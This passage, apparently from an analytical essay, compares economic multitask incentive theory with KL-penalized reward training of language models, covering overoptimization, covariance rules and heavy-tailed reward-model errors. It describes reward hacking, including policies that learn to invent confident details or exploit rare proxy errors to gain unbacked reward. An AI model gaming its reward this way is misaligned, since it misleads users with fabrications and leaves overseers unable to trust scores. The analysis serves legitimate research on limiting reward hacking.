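Many other researchers have looked for a fall in quality and found little or none. In their review, Hong and colleagues argue that the employer could usually see the quality, even if the contract didn't mention it. Hossain and List (2012) tested a bonus for quantity in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found that quality did not fall. In a study by Lazear (2000), workers earned a piece rate for installing windshields but had to replace defective ones at their own cost.

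In a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014), the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic referees to meet a deadline, and they worked much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter. People may therefore maintain the quality of unrewarded work when somebody who matters to them can see it. Hong and colleagues recommend that an employer who cannot pay for some part of a job at least try to observe it.

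According to the same review, experiments in Kenya and India found that performance pay for teachers raised pupils' results on the rewarded measures without harming results on the unrewarded ones. This doesn't quite match what opponents of test-based pay expected, and it counts against strong competition between rewarded and unrewarded measures. It doesn't settle how performance pay affects curiosity, which may not show up on any test.

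In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) show through a series of laboratory and field experiments that a piece rate can produce higher quality as well as higher quantity than a fixed wage. The multitask model does not predict the higher quality. Their explanation is that workers do not know how well the employer can check their work. When an employer offers a piece rate, workers infer that the employer monitors efficiently, so they take more care.

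The experiments suggest a danger in lowering a piece rate. An employer who replaces it with a salary to protect quality may lead workers to conclude that nobody is checking. The 1991 model excludes this inference because both sides know from the start what the employer can measure.

The size of the salary may matter as well. In another experiment that Hong and colleagues review, Kim and Slonim (2012) found that people doing data entry worked more accurately, but no faster, when they were paid a high fixed wage. This supports the premise that people supply some quality without a reward for it, but it conflicts with the model's assumption that the size of the salary has no effect on effort.

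### Specialists in Quebec

In 1999 the government of Quebec offered its hospital specialists a contract much like the one that multitask theory recommends. Most specialists had earned a fee for each service. The new mixed system paid 300 Canadian dollars for each half-day in hospital plus a fee for each service that was, on average, 41% of the old one. A department could switch only by a unanimous vote. The government wanted, among other things, for doctors to spend more time with each patient.

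Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, compared 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who kept the old fees, using data from 1996 to 2000. The doctors who switched provided 6.15% fewer billable services and spent 2.57% less time seeing patients. Dumont and colleagues calculate that time per service rose by 3.81%, which they take as a possible sign of better care.

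The doctors also spent 14.7% less time on research and about 7.9% more on teaching and administration, although the latter estimate is only marginally significant. The new daily payment covered teaching and administration but not research. The doctors thus seem to have shifted effort towards the activities that the contract now paid for, as expected if activities compete for their time.

Time per service is a weak measure of quality because it includes time between patients and doesn't show whether patients got better. The increase also disappears when Dumont and colleagues use general practitioners as the comparison group, because services and hours then fall by almost the same percentage. They trust the comparison with other specialists more, since general practitioners' working hours were already following a different trend before the reform.

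Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2023), in *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System*, looked at what happened to the patients. They followed 320,441 people through 143 hospitals from 1996 to 2016 and compared departments that switched with departments that did not. This is the most direct test here of whether a lower rate improves quality, and the results go the wrong way for the theory:

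- The risk that a patient returned to the same department with the same diagnosis within 30 days rose by 17.8%.
- The risk of death within a year of going home rose by 6.2%.
- The risk of death in hospital did not change significantly.
- Patients stayed in hospital about 0.75 days longer, which could reflect more thorough care or more complications.

Only about 2% of stays at home ended in a readmission of this kind, so a 17.8% increase means roughly three or four more per thousand discharges. An earlier study of one teaching hospital (Echevin and Fortin, 2014) found longer stays but no overall change in readmissions.

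Echevin and colleagues point out that care can get worse when doctors have less reason to hurry, because a doctor receives the same daily payment however well he treats his patients. A doctor who cares a great deal about his patients may use the freedom to take more time with them, but one who cares less may do less. The researchers also think that some doctors moved their time to teaching and administration. On this account, the reform weakened the reward for quantity and also added a reward for other tasks that compete with care.

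Another possibility is that the old fees rewarded part of quality along with quantity, so cutting them reduced both. The mixed system paid nothing extra for most follow-up visits, which may help prevent readmissions. Neither team tested this possibility.

The departments chose whether to switch, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. A department with many complicated cases had more to gain from a daily payment, and its patients would have been more likely to return or die anyway. Echevin and colleagues adjust for diagnosis, other illnesses, hospital and specialty, and find no significant difference in trends before the reform. But they could not adjust separately for every department in every hospital, and they had no source of random variation in who switched.

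In a department's first two years under the mixed system, the increase in readmissions was not significant, but after ten years or more it was 40%. Dumont and colleagues' data end in 2000, so both teams could be right if doctors spent longer on each service at first and became less careful later. But only early adopters could have spent ten years under the system, and pediatrics and psychiatry, which switched fastest, were among the specialties with the largest increases in readmissions. Part of the apparent decline in quality over time may therefore reflect which departments switched early.

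### What the evidence supports

Workers give up some quality when an employer starts to reward quantity, at least if they can work faster and believe nobody can trace careless work to them. The effect is far from universal, and in the Chinese factories it was small enough that the firms still got more good output.

The evidence that a weaker reward restores quality is much poorer. The factory workers seem to have gone back to their earlier standard after a day's bonus, while the patients of Quebec's specialists did worse under lower fees. The factory workers returned to a contract under which they had done careful work a day or two before, whereas most of the specialists had earned fees for years, so the government could only guess how they would treat patients when the fees mattered less. An employer who has seen good work under fixed pay therefore has a much better reason to weaken an incentive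 than one who only assumes it will follow.

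## How the strength of an incentive translates into reward training

A school district that thinks its bonus is too strong can halve it. At 50 dollars a point instead of 100, a teacher may decide that an extra evening of preparing drills is not worth the effort. Halving the rewards in reinforcement learning need not have this effect. A policy that collects the highest possible expected reward still does so after the designer divides every reward by two, or by a thousand, because the same outputs have the highest scores.

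The teacher reacts to the size of the bonus because she weighs it against her effort. The builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof did not care which task an hour went to, so even a tiny bonus for speed took all his time. A policy that only maximizes reward is like the builder. A reward can therefore be weak only in comparison with something that pulls the other way, such as another reward or a cost of changing behaviour. (The size of a reward may also affect how fast a training algorithm learns, but that matters only if training stops early.)

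### The KL penalty as a cost of effort

A KL penalty supplies such a cost. Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π, π0)

where r is the proxy reward of an output, E[r] is its average under the policy, and π0 is the reference policy. The KL coefficient β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy gives an output y the probability

π(y) = π0(y)·exp(a·r(y)) / Z, with a = 1/β

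where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Mathematicians call this policy an exponential tilt of π0. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that it is the only optimum. To see why, write π* for the tilt. The definition of KL divergence then gives, for any policy π,

E[r] − β·KL(π, π0) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second penalizes differences from π*, so the best choice is π*.

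Dividing the objective by β turns it into a·E[r] − KL, where a = 1/β is the optimization pressure. An agent on a piece rate maximizes the piece rate times his measured output, minus his cost of effort. Here a acts as the piece rate and the KL divergence acts as the cost. At a = 0 the policy is π0, so the reference policy is the default behaviour. At a = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds against another output by 2.72, and at a = 2 by 7.39.

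If β stays fixed, halving the rewards has the same effect as halving a. But developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. Halving the rewards then changes nothing, because β halves along with them, and the target determines how strong the incentive is.

Real training only approximates the tilt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) expect common training algorithms to come close to it if they run nearly to convergence and the language model is flexible enough to represent the result.

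### When more pressure raises true value

Let V be the true value of an output. Its average under pressure a is the sum of π0·exp(a·r)·V over all outputs, divided by Z. Differentiating this ratio with respect to a gives

slope of E[V] = E[V·r] − E[V]·E[r] = Cov(V, r)

with every average taken under the current policy. The covariance is positive when outputs that score above the current average also tend to be worth more than average. As long as it is positive, a little more pressure raises true value. Pressure that starts at zero should therefore increase until the covariance reaches zero.

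Replacing V with r gives the slope of the proxy reward, which is the variance of r. Variance is never negative, so the proxy reward keeps rising even if true value falls. Overoptimization can therefore look like success on the training curve.

Several papers contain versions of this rule. Shapira and colleagues study how often a language model agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that under weak pressure, the change in this or any other behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's covariance with the reward under the reference policy. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same slope for a student model trained toward a teacher model. If the teacher's preferences covary negatively with the reward, a small step toward the teacher lowers the student's reward.

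These results concern the first step away from a starting policy, but they extend to any pressure because tilting by a and then by b is the same as tilting once by a + b. Any policy along the way can therefore serve as the new starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this fact to analyse runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, k rounds with coefficient β give the same policy as one round with β/k. In the paper's experiments, the two methods matched on proxy reward, but the repeated resets produced significantly higher true reward. So the path of training can matter as well as the total pressure, and the covariance rule describes only the ideal path.

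Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state the zero-covariance condition directly. They work with a method that involves no training. It draws several answers from the reference policy and picks one at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the answer's score. Their algorithm finds the best pressure by using a sample of outputs whose proxy and true scores the designer knows.

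### A running example

Suppose a user asks a language model about a technical standard. The model may give a vague, useless answer, a specific and correct one, or one that is specific and confident but invented. The invented answer is an exploit, meaning an output that earns a high score through a flaw in the proxy.

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward r | True value V |
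|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −5 |

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that when we can list all the outputs like this, we can calculate the divergence and the true value exactly at every level of pressure.

| Pressure a | Probability of good | Probability of exploit | Expected r | Expected V | Covariance of V and r | KL divergence (nats) |
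|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.004 | 0.152 | 0.119 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.179 | 0.010 | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.004 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.017 | 0.260 | 0.123 | −0.080 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.288 | 0.064 | 0.480 | −0.033 | −0.659 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.204 | 0.948 | −0.684 | −2.075 | 1.215 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.749 | 2.414 | −3.577 | −2.431 | 4.860 |

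True value peaks at 0.130 when a is about 0.81 (a KL coefficient of 1.23). At a = 1.23 the policy is no better than before training, and above a = 1.45 its true value is negative. As a grows without limit, the policy tends toward using only the exploit and its true value tends toward −5. Without a KL penalty, training would lead to that limit however small the rewards were.

An output gains probability as long as its score is above the policy's current average. The good answer keeps gaining until the average score reaches 1, which happens when the pressure a is about 2.04. But the exploit gains faster, going from one for every 90 good answers at the start to one for every 18 at a = 0.81. Since an exploit does five times as much harm as a good answer does good, the harm from added exploits exceeds the benefit from added good answers long before good answers start to become less common.

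The covariance under the reference policy is positive here, so checking it before training would correctly indicate that some pressure helps, but not that too much does harm. Shapira and colleagues describe the same danger for sycophancy, where a few rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of change as pressure grows. They also argue that a behaviour hardly increases if the reference policy almost never shows it. That conclusion is safe only under weak pressure, since in the example a behaviour rises from one in a thousand to one in five at a = 2.

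A designer might not know that the exploit exists. If he has experts judge 1,000 outputs from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none of the outputs is an exploit. In that case, he would estimate a positive covariance at every pressure and conclude that more pressure is always better.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the proxy overrates many different bad outputs that are rare under the reference policy. The designer obtains true labels for a sample of outputs and corrects the proxy on only those outputs. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of one in a thousand. Their theorem implies that, once pressure is high enough to expose the proxy's errors, even 70,000 labels on samples from the reference policy would leave more than a tenth of the trained policy's outputs bad, with 95% confidence. About 1,540 labels are enough if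 the samples come from a distribution that favours outputs that training could make common. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a reward model can learn from one labelled mistake to recognize similar ones.

The advice to stop at zero covariance is also flawed because the covariance can reach zero more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true value has at most one turning point for any true reward, but this seems too general. Suppose the example had a fourth output, with a probability of one in a trillion, a score of 10 and a true value of 1. True value would still rise to 0.130 and then fall, reaching about −2.4 near a = 2.7, but it would then climb toward 1. The theorem does hold if true value only rises and then falls as the score increases, as it does among the original three outputs.

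### Nobody bears the KL cost

The correspondence between contracts and tilts can be exact. In the quadratic contract example, s measured how strongly the measured task x and the unmeasured task y competed for the agent's effort. Suppose now that x and y are two qualities of a model's output, and that the proxy reward is x. Under the reference policy, let x and y be jointly normal with mean zero, variance 1/(1 − s²) each, and correlation −s. Pressure a then shifts the average x to a/(1 − s²) and the average y to −s·a/(1 − s²), which are the efforts the agent chose at a piece rate of a. The KL divergence from the reference policy is ½x² + ½y² + s·x·y, evaluated at those averages, which equals the agent's cost of effort.

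Yet the best optimization pressure differs from the best piece rate. The principal has to pay the agent enough to make up for his effort, so the cost of effort reduces the surplus they share. Nobody bears the KL penalty in the same way, since a policy one nat from the reference policy takes no more compute to run than the reference policy itself. A designer who wants true value should therefore maximize E[V] and use the KL term only to steer the policy.

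This changes the answer in the quadratic example. If the designer gains p for each unit of x and q for each unit of y, expected true value changes by (p − q·s)·a/(1 − s²), which is linear in the pressure a. With p = 1, q = 1 and s = 0.5, it rises by 0.67 for every unit of pressure, so no finite pressure is best, whereas the best piece rate was 0.5. With q = 3 it falls from the start, so the best pressure is zero. The best piece rate was intermediate because effort had a real cost, and without that cost the best pressure in this example is either zero or unlimited.

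Training can therefore have an intermediate optimum only if the covariance falls as pressure rises. The covariance is constant under the normal distribution. In the running example, it falls because pressure makes the exploit more common, and the exploit has the highest score and the lowest value. The exploit is closer to the manipulation that Baker and Holmström discuss than to an omitted task, because the proxy rewards something harmful.

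Dandapanthula and colleagues instead treat divergence as a real loss, judging a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. A designer could defend this if moving away from the reference policy damaged something that his account of true value, V, left out, such as fluent writing. But the KL divergence would then be only a rough measure of that damage, and he would do better to include the damage itself in V if he could.

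### No premium for risk

One economic reason for a low piece rate is that the agent dislikes uncertain pay, and weak incentives insure it against luck. Training maximizes the average reward, so a 50% chance of two points counts the same as one point for certain. The risk premium is therefore zero, and the insurance argument does not apply.

Under some methods, uncertainty raises an output's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers a reward model that gives a range of possible scores for an output instead of a single number. Under one natural way of combining these scores with a KL penalty, the output's effective reward is β·ln E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average score. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², it equals the average plus ½aσ², where a = 1/β. A risk-averse agent would instead subtract an amount for uncertainty. At a = 1, an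 output with an average score of 1 and a variance of 1 would have an effective reward of 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom did not think their theory needed risk aversion. They point out in a note that the agent's dislike of work can replace it when the principal cannot observe the full benefit of that work. A model in training has no such dislike either, so the substitute doesn't help.

Noise in the proxy can do harm even without risk aversion. Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. Selecting the output with the highest proxy score likewise favours outputs whose scores are too high.

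This is a reason to limit pressure, but not to avoid it altogether. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a proxy that equals a positive constant times true value, plus noise independent of true value. Starting from zero pressure, expected true value rises with pressure at a rate equal to that constant times the average variance of true value among the available options. So some pressure helps whenever the options differ in value. How much pressure is safe depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

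### Competition and unpaid quality

Probabilities sum to one, so an output can become more common only if others become rarer. Outputs therefore compete with each other, but the multitask model requires competition between qualities, such as detail and truth. A single answer can have both, and rewarding detail makes true answers less common only if detailed answers are already less likely to be true.

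The covariance makes this precise. Suppose true value is the proxy score plus some unmeasured quality u. Then

Cov(V, r) = Var(r) + Cov(u, r)

The first term is positive, so more pressure lowers true value only if each extra point of score comes with an average loss of more than one point of u across the current policy's outputs. In the normal example, the strength of competition is the negative correlation between the two qualities. A designer who can judge u could estimate this correlation from a sample of outputs, but an employer can hardly observe how tasks compete in an employee's mind.

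Finite resources can also create competition. If answers are limited to 300 words, more detail leaves less room for caveats. This limit makes detail and caveats negatively correlated among answers of that length, so the covariance already includes its effect. A limit that outputs rarely reach may produce no such correlation.

The case for weak incentives also assumes that the agent does good unmeasured work without being paid for it. In training, the equivalent behavior has to come from the reference policy, because tilting that policy toward higher reward only changes how often its existing outputs appear. If the reference policy never produces a truthful answer, the tilted policy won't either, so using a weaker tilt can't preserve truthfulness.

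In contract theory, the incentive should usually be weaker when the agent already does good work without being paid for it, because a strong incentive puts that work at risk. In training, a better reference policy can justify stronger optimization pressure, because the best pressure depends on how true value varies with the score as well as on how good the default is on average. If the exploit in the running example were ten times rarer and ordinary outputs took up the difference, the best pressure would rise from 0.81 to about 1.85, and the peak true value would rise from 0.130 to 0.294.

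Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof that a fixed salary can be best also assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two ways of spending his time follows the principal's wishes. Tilting the reference policy toward higher reward instead leaves the relative odds of two equally scored outputs unchanged, however strong the pressure. If 80% of the answers with a given score were truthful before training, 80% of them will be truthful afterwards. The reference policy therefore determines how ties are settled, whether or not the result matches the designer's wishes. Without the KL penalty, the objective does not favor either output.

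The other premise is that the unmeasured task is essential, which is why even the smallest bonus ruins the builder's work. Under a KL penalty, a small increase in pressure changes the probabilities only slightly, so there is no sudden drop. Zero pressure, the counterpart of a fixed salary, can be best only if the covariance between the proxy and the true reward is zero or negative under the reference policy. Khalaf and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the proxy is always at odds with the true reward and the reference policy is the best choice.

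### Carrying the lesson over to reward design

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask argument to reward design without requiring a KL penalty. They observe that fetching coffee is two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. In their self-driving car example, the designer rewards speed less so that the reward for cooperative driving, which is much less reliable, can have its full effect. They add that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

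With two rewards, the designer can weaken one relative to the other, so this advice avoids the problem of scale. It doesn't work if the car has neither a reward for cooperation nor a penalty for changing its behaviour, because a car that maximizes only a reward for speed drives the same way whether that reward is small or large.

When a car is trained with one reward for speed and an unreliable one for cooperation, whether to lower the speed reward depends on whether the cooperation reward is merely noisy or systematically wrong. In Holmstrom's lecture example, a noisy but unbiased measure of quality lowers the best pay rate for quantity only if the agent dislikes risk. A car that maximizes expected reward is indifferent to risk, so it should receive both rewards at full strength if the cooperation reward is right on average for every way of driving. If the cooperation reward is systematically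 wrong, for instance because it misses most discourteous manoeuvres, there is a case for lowering the speed reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask where quality comes from when the incentive does not reward it. They imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it does not reduce the reward. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. She knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and that she may have to pay for the vase or damage her reputation if she breaks it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for machines will also need to draw on norms from outside the reward.

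A language model's reference policy may supply some of these norms, since it learned from text by people who mostly share them. A robot that starts training with random movements has no such default. A KL penalty toward those movements would make the robot less efficient at carrying boxes without making it more careful around vases.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2025) restates the analogy for language models. The developer or user is the principal, the language model is the agent, and a contract is an action paired with a reward. The paper describes a model as "rejecting" a contract when training fails to converge on the desired output. This is a much looser idea of consent than contract theory's, in which a human agent signs only if the pay covers his cost of effort, so the principal has to take that cost into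 account.

### Wang and Huang's proposition

In the model behind Wang and Huang's claim that reward training is a precise instance of the multitask problem, effort on each dimension of quality has diminishing returns. The principal attaches a weight w to each dimension, and the evaluation attaches a reward r to the dimensions it covers. The system behaves as if its own weights were

λ·r + (1 − λ)·w for a dimension that the evaluation covers

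(1 − λ)·w for a dimension that it leaves out

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. An omitted dimension keeps only a share 1 − λ of its proper weight, while every covered dimension keeps more than that share. With a fixed budget, effort then moves from the omitted dimensions to the covered ones, and the overall result is worse than the principal's ideal. Wang and Huang allow that an omitted dimension can benefit when work on a covered one happens to improve it too, but they expect this to reduce the distortion rather than remove it.

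The proposition does little to support weak rewards, because its assumptions already favour them. When λ is zero, the system has the same weights as the principal and does exactly what he wants. In general, it maximizes a weighted average of the principal's objective and the evaluation score, and shifting weight to the score can never make the outcome better for the principal. Weaker incentives therefore help, or at least do no harm, whatever the evaluation measures.

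The fixed budget also weakens the case for a reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal might want to pay a bonus because it can persuade the agent to do more work in total. Wang and Huang's system always uses its whole budget, so a reward can only reallocate effort, which doesn't help because the effort was already in the right place.

A small example shows how much the true value depends on the default behaviour. Suppose effort is split between two dimensions with a total budget of 1, and the evaluation covers only the first dimension. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the two efforts, and the principal's weights and the reward all equal 1. The table gives the true value for three kinds of default behaviour. Only the first kind satisfies Wang and Huang's assumption.

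| Influence of the evaluation, λ | Default shares the principal's weights | Default cares only about the omitted dimension | Default cares only about the covered dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In the first case, it is best to give no reward. In the second, a reward of moderate strength is best, because it gets the system to do measured work that it would otherwise neglect. In the third, weakening the reward does not help, because the default includes no unmeasured quality for the system to return to.

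Reference policies have flaws, which is why developers train them further, so there is little reason to expect the first case to hold exactly. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. The system's behaviour without evaluation would also give a designer some evidence about which column of the table is closest to his case.

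## KL penalties toward a reference policy

Developers usually apply the KL penalty by changing the reward. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token has one probability under the current policy and another under the reference policy. For every token in an answer, the training program computes

β × ln(current probability / reference probability)

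and subtracts the total from the answer's score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, write the standard objective in this form. The total can be negative for a single answer, but its average over the policy's answers is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. If the current policy gives each of 400 tokens 1.3 times its reference probability, the log-ratios sum to 400 × ln 1.3, or about 105 nats. With β = 0.005, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by about half a point.

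Choosing β can be hard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, had trouble with a fixed penalty per token. Once their policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning. They instead capped the divergence over a whole conversation at a fixed number of nats. Adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target has a similar effect.

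### Why developers use a penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the KL penalty's main purpose as limiting the harm from errors in the reward model. A policy that stays close to the reference policy should encounter fewer of these errors. This resembles the economic argument for weak incentives, because the designer gives up some proxy reward to protect something the proxy measures badly.

Another reason for the penalty is to keep answers diverse. Without it, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. That would disappoint a user who wants ten ideas for a story, even if the reward model judged every idea correctly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the penalty without assuming any error in the reward. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief about which answers are best and the reward as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives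 the exponential tilt, which training with the penalty approximates. On this view, improving the reward model doesn't justify lowering β.

A KL limit can also keep training stable. Many training algorithms estimate the value of an action from outputs that a recent version of the policy produced, and these estimates become unreliable if the policy changes too much at once. This justifies staying close to the recent policy more than staying close to the original one, because many small updates can still add up to a large change.

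Diversity and stability are reasons for a KL penalty that have no counterpart in the theory of weak incentives. A developer may be right to keep the penalty for either reason, but neither depends on the reward leaving something out.

### Rent-seeking language models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how much a penalized policy gains in true quality, which they estimated by averaging the scores of two larger gold reward models. The policies had one to two billion parameters. The Qwen and Llama proxy reward models predicted preferences on new answer pairs with the same accuracy, 79.8%. They ran each of the four combinations of policy and proxy with three random seeds and β = 0.005.

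They use "rent" for gains in proxy reward that are not matched by gains in gold reward. To calculate the share of a policy's improvement that is rent, they divide the gain in gold reward by the gain in proxy reward and subtract the result from one. The table gives this share early in training, when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was 4 nats, and at the end of training.

| Policy and proxy | Unbacked share at 4 nats | Unbacked share at step 600 |
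|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | −14% | 43% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 45% | 61% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 17% | 66% |

The negative figure means that gold reward rose more than proxy reward. By the end, the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from their reference policies. In every combination, proxy reward was a better measure of gold reward near the reference policy than far from it, as the first reason for the penalty requires.

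Gold reward levelled off fairly late. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370, and nearly all the later gain in proxy reward came without a gain in gold reward. Training was still worthwhile, since two judge models from another family rated the final policy's answers above the starting policy's in about 67% of comparisons for this pairing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty and also tried other values of β. Gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at β = 0.001, and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05. A larger fall is expected under a weaker penalty, but there was only one run at each of these settings. The largest fall they report across their runs was 0.10, so at least one run with a penalty stronger than 0.001 apparently fell further than the run at 0.001. They report no run without a penalty, which would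 be the natural comparison. The size of the fall also doesn't show which β is best, since a strong penalty can prevent a fall by preventing the rise before it. The models are small, all the prompts are in English, and a longer run might have ended differently.

Better measurement helped more clearly. In further runs with the Qwen policy and proxy, the researchers audited some answers during training. An audited answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set margin.

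| Answers audited | Size of fine | Comparisons won against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% |
| 2% | 50 | 67% |
| 5% | 20 | 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71% |
| All, using gold scores throughout | – | 76% |

In the three middle rows, where the expected fine was the same, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rare large fines, which let a few answers dominate a training update. The proxy's accuracy also mattered. When they picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers without training the policy, the unbacked share fell from 42% to 17% as the proxy's training data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 answer pairs.

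An employer in the same position would do better to inspect some of the work than to cut the bonus. The results also suggest that inaccurate measurement caused much of the problem. If so, there should be less reason for a strong penalty as reward models improve.

### Flaws that are already common

The penalty did not stop policies trained on the Qwen proxy from inventing details more often than before, because it was far smaller than the reward they gained by doing so. The Qwen policy's rate rose from 83% to 97% of probes. If we treat these percentages as probabilities, that change requires a divergence of only 0.10 nats, which at β = 0.005 gives a penalty of 0.0005 standard deviations of reward. In the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details at least 0.46 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, so the same change raised the reward by about 0.06 standard deviations,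 more than a hundred times the penalty.

The rise in unanswered questions under the Llama proxy was much larger, but its KL penalty was also small. Raising the Llama policy's share of unanswered questions from 21% to 98% requires a KL divergence of 1.44 nats, which incurs a penalty of 0.007 standard deviations of reward.

If a behaviour has probability p under the reference policy, a policy can always adopt it with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. This is 2.3 nats for a behaviour with a probability of one in ten, and 13.8 nats for one in a million. At β = 0.005, the penalty for even the second is only 0.07 standard deviations of reward. A penalty of this size mostly discourages many small changes in wording from accumulating, and does little to discourage a single change of strategy, which may matter far more to the user.

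A stronger penalty would discourage rare strategies, but it could not have made these policies honest, because the reference policies already invented details in most of their answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits exploitation only if a policy has to move far from the reference policy to exploit the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them without moving far.

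Consider a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that, with a small probability ε, it gives an answer scoring above some high threshold t. Write P for the probability of such a score under the reference policy. The change raises the average proxy reward by about ε·t or more. It costs about

ε × ln(ε / P)

nats, which is less than ε × ln(1/P). Everything depends on how fast P shrinks as t grows. The table compares a light tail, where P = e^(−t), with a heavy one, where P = 1/t³. In every row ε·t is 10, so the policy gains about 10 points of proxy reward or more.

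| Threshold t | Share of extreme answers ε | Cost with the light tail (nats) | Cost with the heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

The gain always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence with the light tail, but with the heavy tail the required divergence goes to zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme errors. The policy in the last row achieves a large gain in proxy reward with almost no divergence. It gives the same answers as the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its average true value hardly changes unless true value is also heavy-tailed.

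However large β is, the penalized objective has no maximum. If we hold ε at 1% and increase t, the gain grows in proportion to t, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of t. A fixed KL target may be worse than a fixed β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that under a target, a policy can best raise its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. Under a fixed β, both the divergence and the true value may keep growing, depending on how training proceeds.

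Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of true value, because the covariance between true value and the proxy is then never negative. Without independence, a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality can still fail. Suppose its errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and the excellent ones are not selected even when selection is very strong.

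The paper also tests two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous. Since random sampling seldom finds extreme cases, the paper also reports a search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

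These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it cannot rule out extreme errors elsewhere. The October 2026 experiments offer some indirect evidence against heavy-tailed errors in newer reward models. Such errors would let a policy gain a great deal of unbacked reward while staying very close to the reference policy, but the policies in those experiments were more than 100 nats from it by the end, and the unbacked share was higher then than at 4 nats.

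The heavy-tail result requires only that the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. It does not depend on the economic argument, so it holds even if no tasks compete and the proxy measures every quality that matters. A low piece rate is a sensible response to noisy measurement when an employee dislikes risk, but when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them under any optimization pressure above zero. Limiting the reward itself is a better remedy.

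### When the reference policy is an imitation

Cohen and colleagues show that keeping a language model close to its reference policy does not necessarily keep it close to what people would do. Developers may hope that it does because the reference policy began as an imitation of human writing.

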